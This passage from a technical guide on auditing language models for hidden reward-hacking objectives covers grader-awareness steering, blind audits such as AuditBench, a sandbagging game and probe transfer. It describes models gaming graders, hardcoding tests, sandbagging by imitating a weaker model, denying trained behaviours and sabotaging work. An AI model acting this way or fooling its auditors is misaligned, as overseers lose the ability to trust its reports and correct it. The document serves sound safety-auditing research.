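Anthropic also compared checkpoints from different stages of training and found that, in the high-risk environments, both nominal and exploitative awareness increased, nominal more so. This trend could be false if the NLA describes the activations of some checkpoints more accurately than others. Anthropic's third measure avoids that problem because it uses only the model's written reasoning. A monitor searched the reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that did not exist in the task, which might come from the model imagining what a grader wants. The monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA, but the share it flagged also rose over training.

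The rise is consistent with the results of Højmark and colleagues, who found that the choices of OpenAI's o3 followed the grader's preferences more at a late checkpoint than at an early one. But nominal awareness can increase without any change in a model's choices.

Grader awareness was low in transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, so the model seems to respond to something about the training environments rather than to coding in general. This is good news for most purposes, but it is another reason not to look for a residual objective only in ordinary use. Finding grader awareness in training environments also does not show that it affects the model's work for users.

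### Suppressing the awareness to see what changes

All of these results are correlations. The model might represent its grader without that representation affecting its behavior. To test whether it has an effect, Anthropic used steering, which means changing the model's activations while it works and observing what it does differently.

Anthropic built three steering directions in the same way as the probes, by comparing the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" with longer ones. One longer phrase said that the assistant was in a training environment and would be graded. Another said that it was exploiting its language model judge, and the third that it was using a style that explicitly exploited such a judge. If v is the difference at a given layer, suppressing it means replacing each activation h there with

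h′ = h − αcv.

The constant c is the same for every layer, and Anthropic chose it so that a strength of α = 1 corresponds to the average size of an activation in the middle layer. Typical strengths are much smaller. A parallel experiment on awareness of being tested used α = 0.01, a shift of about 1% of that size. For the grader experiment, Anthropic also used a strength low enough that it barely affected output quality.

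It applied this to a random sample of the high-risk coding environments and counted three habits in the text the model wrote for users:

- hedging minor decisions by presenting them as judgement calls;
- "virtue signalling", or drawing attention to its own good conduct;
- explicitly declaring that it had followed the user's instructions.

All three became less common. The environments' score for behaviour also fell, with the largest drop for the direction most specifically about exploiting a judge. The content and strategy of the solutions seemed largely unchanged, although Anthropic did not quantify this.

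The simplest explanation is that training rewarded these ways of presenting work, and that grader awareness makes the model more likely to use them. The drop in reward supports this less than it may seem to, because if the grader gives higher scores to declarations of compliance, removing them for any reason will lower the reward.

Steering can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to graders, so the effect of a grader direction has to be compared with the effects of unrelated control directions. Anthropic included one control, the difference between "The train arrived at the station." and "The train left the station." It shows the effect of disturbing the activations without removing anything relevant. One control is too few, because a grader direction with no special effect would still have a 50% chance of producing a larger effect than the control. With n comparable controls, the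 chance of exceeding all of them by luck is 1/(n + 1), so an auditor needs 19 controls to bring it down to 5%. Testing three grader directions doesn't make up for the missing controls, because the three share a starting phrase and much of their meaning.

Anthropic ran into this problem in its work on awareness of being tested. When it suppressed three directions related to testing in Claude Opus 4.8, at a strength of 0.10, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more in simulated scenarios. But suppressing unrelated directions had the same effects, though usually smaller, and one unrelated direction reduced mentions of tests about as much as the relevant ones did. The steering also measurably damaged the model's output. In the June experiment, at a tenth of that strength, the damage was negligible, but only one of the three directions clearly affected both mentions of tests and misbehavior.

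An auditor who suspects that a representation of the grader drives a certain behaviour should make several comparisons.

| Comparison | Other explanation it tests | Result that favours the grader explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress many random and unrelated directions of the same size | Any disturbance would do this | The grader direction has a larger effect than almost all of them |
| Suppress a direction for "training episode" that does not involve grading | The idea of training matters, not the grader | The grader direction has a clear additional effect |
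| Suppress a direction for "a colleague will read this" | The model writes differently for any reader | The grader direction has a larger effect |
| Measure answer length, correct code and habits that the grader does not reward | The model has become terser or less capable | These change little |
| Add the grader direction instead of subtracting it | The change is a side effect of pushing the model off course | The behaviour becomes more common |

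A random direction tests the effect of adding noise, but it may have little influence because the model does not use it for anything. An unrelated direction, such as the difference between the two train sentences, tests the effect of moving the activations along a direction that has some meaning. The "training episode" comparison matters because all three of Anthropic's longer phrases mention training as well as grading. Answer length matters because a model that writes shorter messages to its users will make fewer declarations of any kind.

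The auditor should also check that the suppression worked by running the NLA or a separately built probe on the steered model. If the representation is still there, the auditor cannot infer anything about its influence from unchanged behaviour. Subtracting a direction at every token can also overshoot, because where the model was not representing a grader, the subtraction may push it into a state it would never normally enter.

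Changing a model's internal representations can have the opposite of the expected effect. In the April card, Anthropic studied SAE features related to breaking rules in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Activating them made destructive actions more likely in some contexts but made the model more cautious in others, apparently because the violation became more prominent. Suppressing a representation of the grader could similarly remove either a motive for exploiting it or a reason for holding back. An auditor should therefore decide in advance which behaviours to measure, and report increases in misconduct as well as decreases.

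### Changing the prompts instead

Anthropic also tried to change the model's behaviour in training environments by rewriting the user's request to be more realistic and replacing parts of the surrounding software with parts from a real deployment. The three habits became less common and the training reward fell, but grader awareness, as measured by the NLA, fell only modestly.

If grader awareness were the only cause of the habits, a large drop in the habits should come with a large drop in awareness. Anthropic concludes that other features of the training prompts also contribute. For instance, a formal list of requirements might lead the model to confirm it has met each one, whether or not it is thinking about a grader. This result is compatible with the steering result, since a behaviour can have more than one cause.

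The measurement could also explain part of the gap. Suppose the edits halved the share of grader-aware tokens in an episode, from 10% to 5%. A sample of 50 tokens would still include at least one of them 92% of the time, compared with 99% before, so the count of aware episodes would hardly change despite the halving. An auditor who compares two versions of a prompt should report the share of tokens as well as the share of episodes.

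These edits also matter to an auditor who makes prompts more realistic so that the model does not suspect a test. The edits removed much of the visible behaviour but left most of the measured awareness in place, so an auditor who judged the corrected model only by what it wrote might have concluded that the grader no longer influenced it.

### What the July card repeated and left out

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 returned to individual cases. A Claude-based investigator used an NLA to examine transcripts that behavioural monitors had flagged as concerning. Most came from an early version of the model. The investigator looked for places where the activations contradicted the stated reasoning or contained information the model had not expressed. Claude grouped the findings and people reviewed the groups. In the first group listed, the model represented its task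 as having a grader or a hidden test to satisfy.

In one example, the model was checking expense claims, and nothing in the prompt mentioned grading. One receipt fell under several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The NLA's descriptions at those tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient". The final answer gave the double-counted total without the note.

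This example is closer to harming a user than the stylistic habits in the June study, because the model gave a wrong figure and left out the warning it had planned. But it is a single case without a steering test. Anthropic's investigator was also looking for such contradictions, in transcripts chosen because something seemed wrong, so they don't provide a rate for the model as a whole.

The section on the model's internals has no estimate of how often grader awareness occurs, no division into nominal and exploitative cases, no comparison of checkpoints and no steering, so it can't show whether the trend Anthropic measured in June continued. This is a reason for auditors to keep at least one measurement the same across models, even if a better one becomes available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1 and is the next place to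 look for comparable rates.

For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also screened 850 transcripts of capability tests for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. In 16, the model found a way to score more points but decided against using it because that would game the test or make the result meaningless. A detector for exploitative awareness might well have flagged these transcripts, although the model behaved as its developers would want.

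### Whether the results are a cause for concern

Anthropic concludes from the June study that grader awareness is worth monitoring but is not a cause for concern about the model's alignment. Anthropic distinguishes two ways awareness could do harm. A model might learn to behave well only when it thinks it is being graded, so that its good behaviour in training does not carry over to deployment. Or training might teach the model a general willingness to exploit whatever measures its success.

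Anthropic has some evidence for the first. Suppressing grader awareness weakened behaviour that training had rewarded, and the awareness was lower in deployment. But this behaviour was a matter of presentation, and Anthropic doubts it was desirable to begin with. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies when it suppressed the awareness.

It has no direct evidence either way on the second. It argues that a general willingness to exploit measures of success should have shown up in its other alignment tests, unless those tests are unrepresentative or the model recognises them as tests. That exception is large, because even Hacker-Opus seemed aligned in ordinary evaluations when no grader was salient, and a model with a weaker form of the same disposition could pass them too.

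Outside testing gives another reason for caution. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 before its release, and Anthropic published the findings in the July card. When the institute asked models to tell real deployment transcripts from synthetic reproductions, Opus 5 was right in 95% of pairs and Mythos 5 in 88%. The institute also notes some evidence that models can act on an awareness of being tested without mentioning it. It therefore could not be confident that good results in its tests represent behaviour in deployment. In its later assessment of the four security incidents, Anthropic described how hard it is to build evaluations that predict real-world behaviour, and found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. Nothing links those failings to grader awareness, but they weaken the argument that a serious problem would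 already have been obvious.

Steering the model towards grader awareness and looking for more exploitation would test the second concern more directly, as Anthropic points out. Qwen3.6-27B became more Machiavellian when steered towards automated grading. This early result makes Anthropic's experiment, which has yet to be run, more important, though it doesn't contradict Anthropic's interpretation of its own model.

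Critics have also questioned the tools. Lek and colleagues measured unsupported claims in NLA descriptions. Anthropic's second classifier and its probes reduce this problem but do not remove it. Steering directions can also mislead. Anthropic reports that Aranguri and Bloom found that one of its directions for awareness of being tested may also make the model more conversational and friendly. Anthropic says its own experiments support this. That direction, like each of the grader directions, came from its own single pair of sentences. A direction built from hundreds of varied pairs would be less likely to include an accidental difference such as tone.

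The published account is also too brief for outsiders to repeat the June study. Anthropic does not explain in detail how it sorted environments into high and low risk, which matters because almost all the exploitative awareness was in one group. To its credit, it discloses its failure with SAEs, but readers cannot tell whether other attempts failed. Before publication, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview compare the alignment assessment with internal discussions. The model judged the assessment fair overall, and noted that Anthropic had limited the detail in a few places for competitive reasons. This gives some reassurance about selective reporting, but the reviewer was another Anthropic model.

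Even with better documentation, steering a finished model would only show how grader awareness affects its behavior now, not how it affected what the model learned during training. A model might learn a habit because it was thinking about its grader, and the habit might later become automatic. Suppressing the awareness in the finished model would then leave the habit unchanged. To measure the earlier influence, researchers would have to suppress the awareness throughout training, or remove the cues that prompt it, and compare the resulting model with one trained normally.

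## Running a blind audit against a hidden objective

In a blind audit, researchers give a test model a known objective and hide it from the auditors, so that a judge can compare the auditors' report with the truth. This comparison isn't possible with a production model, because nobody knows whether it has a drive to exploit graders, and so missed cases can't be counted. Steering can show that a representation of the grader affects what a model does, but not how often an audit would find such a drive if it were there.

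### Planting, hiding and scoring the objective

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how to make models for such an audit. They trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trained on 3,000 conversations generated to show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other way was synthetic document fine-tuning, which Højmark and colleagues used to change a model's beliefs. Here, the model trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluators who had observed the behaviour in it.

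The researchers then tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour, and confirmed that it was stronger than in the original Llama. Without this check, an auditor might have found nothing because the model didn't have the behaviour.

Next, they trained the models not to admit the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues reported when they announced the benchmark in March 2026 that, before this step, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on transcripts on about 9%. An auditor could often have found the behaviour just by asking. An automated attacker therefore collected confessions, and a language model rewrote those answers to remove the confessions. Some models learned only to imitate the rewritten answers, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Others were trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises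 the original confessions. In the March results, KTO cut the confession rate to about 2% for models trained on documents and 1% for those trained on transcripts.

Training can also cause behavior unrelated to the hidden objective. An error in the first KTO data taught the affected models to continue past the end of their answers and write the user's next message. This fault appeared in 20.3% of the sampled audit transcripts, almost all of them from KTO models. If the audit had included clean models, an auditor could have used the fault to identify the altered ones without learning anything about their objectives. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment.

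The auditors then get defined access and a fixed budget. In AuditBench, the auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which can write 25,000 tokens before it has to answer. Human teams get a time limit instead. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an audit led by the UK AI Security Institute in which three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine five models without retraining them, and then 80 more with permission to retrain. The limits imitate the deadlines of a real pre-release audit. The team could build and test its tools before the timed period began, as a working auditor would.

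Before the audit starts, the judge needs a rule about how specific a correct answer has to be. Suppose a model adds chocolate to recipes because it believes that reward models like chocolate. An auditor who reports only a fondness for chocolate has missed the objective behind it. Similarly, "it special-cases impossible tests" and "it picks whatever will score well" are different diagnoses of a reward hacker. A judge who accepts either will report a higher detection rate than one who insists on the second. In AuditBench, a language model compares the agent's answers with a description of the planted behaviour. Taylor and colleagues used a referee, who also scored how clearly the auditors' evidence supported each accusation.

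### Training data, guesses and clean models

An auditor who can search the model's training data may find the objective written there. Whether to allow this depends on whom the audit is meant to represent and where the objective came from. A developer's staff can usually search the data, while an outside institute may have only the model. If the objective was trained in through invented documents, those documents state it outright. Reward hacking that arises in reinforcement learning comes from tasks and graders, so a search might turn up a flaw in a grader but probably no description of what the model learned from it. Allowing data search on a model trained on invented documents could therefore overstate how well auditors would do on a real reward hacker.

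The number of guesses allowed matters just as much. AuditBench allows ten, and the agent succeeds if any of them matches. This works for comparing tools, because a tool that narrows the possibilities is useful even if the right answer is third on the list. But if each guess independently had a 5% chance of matching, at least one of the ten would match about 40% of the time. A developer who received those ten guesses would still have to test them all to find the correct one.

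Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent knows this from its instructions. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can identify a flaw it knows is there. An auditor examining a model that has been trained to stop reward hacking has to decide whether there is a flaw at all. Measuring how often a method wrongly reports a flaw requires including clean models in the audit. Auditors should not know how many clean models there are, or they could reach some verdicts by elimination.

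Clean models are most useful in a blind audit when they look odd. Three of the five models in the main audit by Taylor and colleagues were clean. The team that made the models had trained two of those three to have harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, so an auditor could not succeed just by noticing that a model had been fine-tuned. In an earlier trial with simpler models and no such quirks, the auditors caught one of the two flawed models and accused none of the three clean ones.

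Clean models also call for answers in the form of probabilities, and the scoring rule can distort these. To win, the auditors had to put the probability of a flaw at 90% or more for every flawed model and at 50% or less for every clean one. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence to meet the first requirement. A judge can remove that incentive with a penalty of

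(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the model has the flaw and 0 if it does not. An auditor who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for saying 70%, and 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 for saying 90%. Honesty gives the lowest expected penalty whatever the auditor believes.

### A model trained to exploit reward-model errors

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective of reward hacking and to conceal it, then ran a blind audit of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the objective.

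Sheshadri and colleagues' document generator works from an example story that fits this objective closely. In the story, a fictional Oxford study finds that reward models across the industry favour things users dislike, such as chocolate in unsuitable recipes. A follow-up study finds that reward models also give very low scores to answers in which a model admits that flaws in its training might have shaped its behaviour. If a model believed this, its objective of getting high scores would itself give it a reason to hide the influence of those flaws.

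This audit is the closest of those described here to a search for a residual objective, because the planted aim concerns the grader. The result is encouraging, but four attempts on one model are too few to give a detection rate. Adding more is hard because people who have learned the answer cannot take part again, auditors differ in skill, and expert auditors are scarce.

Anthropic responded by replacing the people with a language-model agent that could chat with the audited model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the 2025 audit in 13% of single runs. It tended to settle on an early hypothesis and stop looking for others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent loop combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

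If runs failed independently, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds would be 1 − 0.87^k, which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. Anthropic pooled many runs but reached only 42%, so probably either the runs tend to fail in the same way or the pooling step loses some correct answers. An auditor should not assume that running an agent ten times gives ten independent chances of finding a flaw.

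Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning. In one successful run, the agent used the model's internals to hypothesise that it recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this in the model's behaviour. Like the chocolate example, this was only a narrow symptom, and the agent still had to work out what connected such symptoms.

Anthropic warns that it used this audit both to develop the agent and to test it. The company took measures against overfitting, but the agent may do worse on a model its developers have never seen. The agent also sometimes struggled in ways a person wouldn't, for example by losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps the agent may not help human auditors.

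In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents natural language autoencoders in an automated audit adapted from this one. These agents found the root cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools. They could succeed without access to the documents that had caused it, and without an autoencoder trained on those documents. That makes the result more relevant to a real reward hacker, whose training may contain no such documents. However, the audit used the same planted objective, so the result does not show that the tool would find a different one.

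### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench extends the automated approach to 56 models. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models, one for each combination of the two ways of planting it and the two ways of training against confession. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 audits.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, scaffolded text completion, raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a helper model writes up to 100 text openings, the model under audit continues each one outside the usual chat format, and the agent reads the results. When the agent could request the same kind of continuations but had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

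Of the five white-box tools, one listed active SAE features, one gave an activation oracle's answers, and one, the logit lens, showed which words were already likely at a middle layer. The other two steered the model, one towards honesty and the other towards confession. How useful the tools were depended on how the researchers had made the model.

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | White-box tools, on average | Black-box tools |
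|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone | 86.6% with scaffolded text completion |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% with scaffolded text completion |
| Transcripts | SFT | About the same as chat alone | Modest gains |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points below chat alone | No gain above 2.1 points |

The tools averaged together in the first row performed very differently. With steering towards honesty, the agent scored 11 points lower than with chat alone on these models, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. The other four white-box tools must therefore have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and steering towards confession accounted for most of the benefit across the benchmark, while SAE features and the logit lens added little.

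The table does not prove that internals are less useful than clever prompting. Scaffolded text completion worked best on models trained on documents, where continuing a document can reproduce what the model learned. It might reveal much less about an exploit learned in reinforcement learning, because the model was not trained on documents describing it. Nearly every tool failed on the models in the bottom row, which had learned a behaviour from examples and had been penalised in training for confessing it. On those models, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone.

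### When the evidence is there and the diagnosis is not

One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles the special-casing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When given an unsolvable programming problem, the Hardcode Test Cases model writes code that returns the expected test values and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE tool showed the agent features on the right subject, such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding problems, never tested for hardcoding, and missed the behaviour.

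To get from that feature to the answer, an auditor would first have to notice that the feature is unexpected. The tool records activations on 50 general questions, such as what the model's goal is, and few of these should have anything to do with programming contests. The auditor would then have to ask what could go wrong when a program is checked against expected outputs, and think of hardcoding. Finally, the auditor would have to pose a problem with no honest solution, since this model has no reason to hardcode when it can solve the problem. The auditor could use the earlier example of a test that gives the fifth prime as 12, and compare the result with the same problem and a correct test. The agent's general coding questions were unlikely to trigger the behaviour, however many it asked.

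Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce relevant evidence without making the agent more successful. Hindsight makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. A feature for input and output formats is evidence of hardcoding only to someone who already suspects it, and a harmless model fine-tuned on contest problems might show the same feature. The researchers' separate test of each tool has the same problem, because the language model that judges whether the tool's output points towards the planted behaviour already knows what that behaviour is, and can count an output as relevant even if it only indicates the right subject.

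Features did lead to a diagnosis of another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent could ask the model about those subjects until the bias appeared, whereas exposing hardcoding required a particular kind of trap. The comparison also slightly favours the tool, because the 12 models that the researchers used to tune it included the regulation model but not the hardcoding one.

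The agent also underused tools that worked. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it could. Giving it summaries from Petri, a tool that automatically holds probing conversations with a model, lowered its overall success rate to 30.9%. Agents with the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

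In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's own audit procedure on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and the other two were clean. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur.

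The automated auditor identified only one of the three on its own. It almost always recorded the other two's sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but left it out of its overall summaries, and those two models' average scores were no worse than the clean models'. The clean models also had faults, including a false report by one acting as a monitor, and these obscured the rarer and more serious evidence. The researcher found most of that evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

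For an audit of internals, the same result is a reason not to rely on a feature's average activation or a probe's average score. The auditor should read the extreme cases and log the hypothesis, test and result for each suspicious feature or description. An audit that finds nothing is more convincing if readers can see that the auditor followed up every lead with a test that could have exposed the flaw.

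### Sandbagging models that misled their auditors

Sandbagging means concealing an ability, for example by doing badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills. It differs from exploiting a grader, but Taylor and colleagues tested probes on it under harder conditions than the other audits did. The red team that made their models was trying to beat the auditors. It trained the two sandbaggers to underperform unless the input contained a password, which let it prove that each model still had the hidden ability. The rules required a statistically significant gain of at least ten percentage points with the password on at least one task. The auditors did not know the passwords.

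The table gives the probability of sandbagging that the auditors assigned to each model.

| Model | What it was | Before they could retrain it | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

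In the first phase, the auditors were right only about Oak, and they wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. They had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts to see whether performance improved. The red team had trained Cedar to reproduce the full output probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, so its mistakes looked like honest ones. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, with the password, but without it made the kind of mistake the weaker model makes and answered 8.

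The auditors suspected the clean models because they expected to find a problem. A language model that reviewed Baobab's transcripts treated Baobab's 49.9% accuracy as a sign that it was aiming for a score that wouldn't look suspicious. Yew was a copy of the auditors' trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors became suspicious when Yew repeated failed commands, because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. Prompts were no more reliable, since some improved the clean models more than they improved Cedar.

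The probes did better. The auditors trained them on true and false statements that each model read while instructed to play an honest or a dishonest character. Probe scores were clearly raised across many tasks on Cedar, more consistently than on any other model. This signal was correct, but the auditors didn't trust it enough to act on it. After the audit, the researchers found that Cedar's scores were also higher without the password than with it, even when they compared only answers that were both correct or both wrong.

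The auditors had reasons to be cautious about the probes. Double negatives set off the probes in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped, and the auditors had no way to subtract the effect. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. The auditors also devised a test for Oak's probe, in which they openly told the model to sandbag. Its performance fell but its deception score did not rise, so they disregarded the probe. Anyone auditing for reward hacking can copy this method by instructing the corrected model to exploit its tests and checking that the probe's score rises. If it doesn't, a low score on ordinary tasks is not evidence that the drive to exploit is gone.

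The researchers tried other internal methods after the audit, when they knew the answers, with mixed results. Probes trained on sandbagging were about as useful as the deception probes and also missed Oak. SAEs revealed some suspicious features in both sandbaggers, including ones for programming errors and hedging. But on the same tasks, the most active feature in the original Llama 3.3 70B, which was not sandbagging, concerned refusing unethical requests, and an auditor could easily have taken that for a sign of sandbagging. The researchers disagree about whether SAEs would have helped.

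Being allowed to retrain the models helped the auditors most. They trained a model on one correct answer to a task and checked whether its performance rose sharply. Cedar improved so much that they changed their verdict. But Baobab also gained ten points on a set of science questions, so an improvement does not prove sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time before retraining Yew or trying the method on the hacking challenges, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Two of their five final verdicts were right.

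The rules barred the red team from training its models against white-box detectors, so the probes' partial success applies only to detectors kept out of training. Taylor and colleagues also point out that one team of auditors and ten models, including the trial, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

A planted flaw may be unnaturally easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. This may explain why programming features appeared when the hardcoding model answered general questions. A disposition that grew over months of reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks could be spread more thinly, with no single subject standing out.

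The way a flaw is planted can also reveal it. One saboteur model that Treutlein and colleagues made, when asked to continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic with vulnerabilities and backdoors. The researchers had created its training examples by telling a model to sabotage and then deleting the instruction, and they suspect that traces of the instruction survived in the examples. Ordinary reward hacking involves no such instruction, so it would not be revealed in this way.

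In other respects, a planted flaw may be harder to find than a natural one. Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging directly into their models, so the models never had to work out when or how to underperform. A model that has to reason about this might leave more evidence in its text and activations. Cedar may simply have imitated a weaker model without representing itself as underperforming on purpose, which would leave a deception probe less to detect. A probe could likewise have less to detect in a reward hacker that special-cases out of habit than in one that works out what its grader misses.

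Training against confession produces models that have learned to deny a behaviour, whereas Hacker-Opus did not appear to know about its own tendency to hack. Both would answer no if an auditor asked, but only a model trained to deny the behaviour might show signs of concealment. Blind audits of such models may therefore reward tools that detect lying, which could be useless on a reward hacker that is unaware of what it does.

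Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that nobody knows which way of making test models produces the closest match to future models, and they recommend testing tools on models made in several ways. Averaged over all tools, their agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on models made with documents and SFT, but in 22.2% on models made with transcripts and KTO, although the 14 behaviours were the same. That gap is wider than the difference in success rate between chat alone and the best tool.

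A more realistic test model would learn to hack through reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks, as Hacker-Opus did, and then go through the developer's usual correction. But the people running the audit may then not know whether the model still has the disposition, and without a known answer they cannot score the auditors. To solve this, the team that makes the model could keep some tasks out of the correction and hide them from the auditors. These tasks would serve a similar purpose to the password in the sandbagging audit. If the corrected model still exploits its grader on them, the team can prove that the disposition survived. The auditors would have to find the disposition without those tasks, as they would in a real model.

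## Comparing the model before and after correction

Researchers plant flaws in test models to check an auditor's answer. The auditor of a corrected model can get a similar check without planting anything if the developers kept a checkpoint from before the correction. That checkpoint learned in ordinary training to exploit its tests.

### The exploiting checkpoint as a positive control

The auditor first fixes the inputs, the layers and tokens to record, the tools, the alarm thresholds and the rules for following up a lead, then applies this procedure to the exploiting checkpoint and afterwards to the corrected model. Suppose the inputs include 100 coding tasks with a faulty test, and the exploiting checkpoint special-cases on 40 of them. If the audit detects 36 of the 40 and then finds nothing in the corrected model, the auditor at least knows that the tools can detect this kind of special-casing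 on these tasks. If it detects only 4, the tools need more work before the corrected model's result is informative. After any change to a tool, the auditor has to run both checkpoints again so that the two results come from the same procedure.

The control is easier than the real target because the old checkpoint cheats openly and often. Checkpoints saved during the correction can serve as harder controls. If the rate of special-casing fell from 40% to 15% and then to 3%, the auditor can see at which point each detector stops working, and any detector that fails at 15% is too weak to find a faint remaining drive.

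A model may stop cheating for a while without having been corrected. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that ran the tests. For about ten training steps, the models often rewrote it, but their own solutions failed the checks they wrote. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. This pattern appeared in all five repetitions for both models. An auditor who saw only the checkpoint from step 20 might have concluded that the model had given up cheating.

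The return to cheating depended on how rarely honest work earned reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct never went back to cheating, but the other model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, still did. The relapse happened during further training, so it does not show that a finished model would relapse in use. It is still a good reason to test the corrected model on problems it can rarely solve honestly, and to ask what further training the developers plan.

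### Testing two probes on two checkpoints

If a probe trained on the old checkpoint flags nothing in the corrected model, the exploitation may be gone, or the corrected model may represent it along a different direction that the old probe cannot detect. To distinguish these cases, the auditor trains one probe on each checkpoint's activations and tests both probes on both checkpoints.

The corrected model produces few exploitative episodes, perhaps none, so the auditor needs another source of examples. The simplest option is to run both models on exploitative and clean transcripts that the old checkpoint generated for the same tasks. The table gives made-up AUCs for four possible outcomes.

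| Old probe on old model | Old probe on corrected model | New probe on old model | New probe on corrected model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | Both models represent exploitation in much the same way |
| 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.96 | The representation has moved, and only the new probe can read it in the corrected model |
| 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.61 | The corrected model no longer separates the two kinds of transcript in a way this type of probe can read |
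| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 | The method does not work even on the known exploiter |

In the third case the auditor should try other layers, other tokens and a non-linear probe before concluding that the information is gone.

None of these outcomes shows whether the corrected model would exploit its grader. Jiang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a probe can detect exploitative code regardless of who wrote it, and an honest model may recognise cheating as well as a dishonest model does. The shared transcripts only establish which probes the auditor can trust on each model. The auditor then applies the probes to the corrected model's own work, on tasks like those used in the correction and on unfamiliar ones.

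| State of the corrected model | Old probe, familiar tasks | Old probe, unfamiliar tasks | New probe, familiar tasks | New probe, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disposition is gone | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Correction suppressed it only in familiar contexts | Silent | Alarms | Silent | Alarms |
| Correction suppressed it in familiar contexts, and the representation moved | Silent | Silent | Silent | Alarms |

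With the old probe alone, the first and last rows look the same. The second row differs from the first only if the unfamiliar tasks happen to contain whatever still triggers the exploit. The new probe also has a weakness, because its training text came from another model. The auditor can check this probe on episodes in which the corrected model is told to exploit its tests.

### How well probes carry over

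Several studies have found that probes still work well after a model is trained further. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, which had learned only from general text. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's chat model and a version trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but AUC on the main test set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

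If the difference between two classes rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a probe along the old direction keeps cos θ of the separation, or 82% at 35°. In the models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than expected from the angle alone. An auditor should therefore measure a probe's accuracy directly instead of inferring it from the angle. The auditor should also check the threshold separately on clean episodes from the corrected model.

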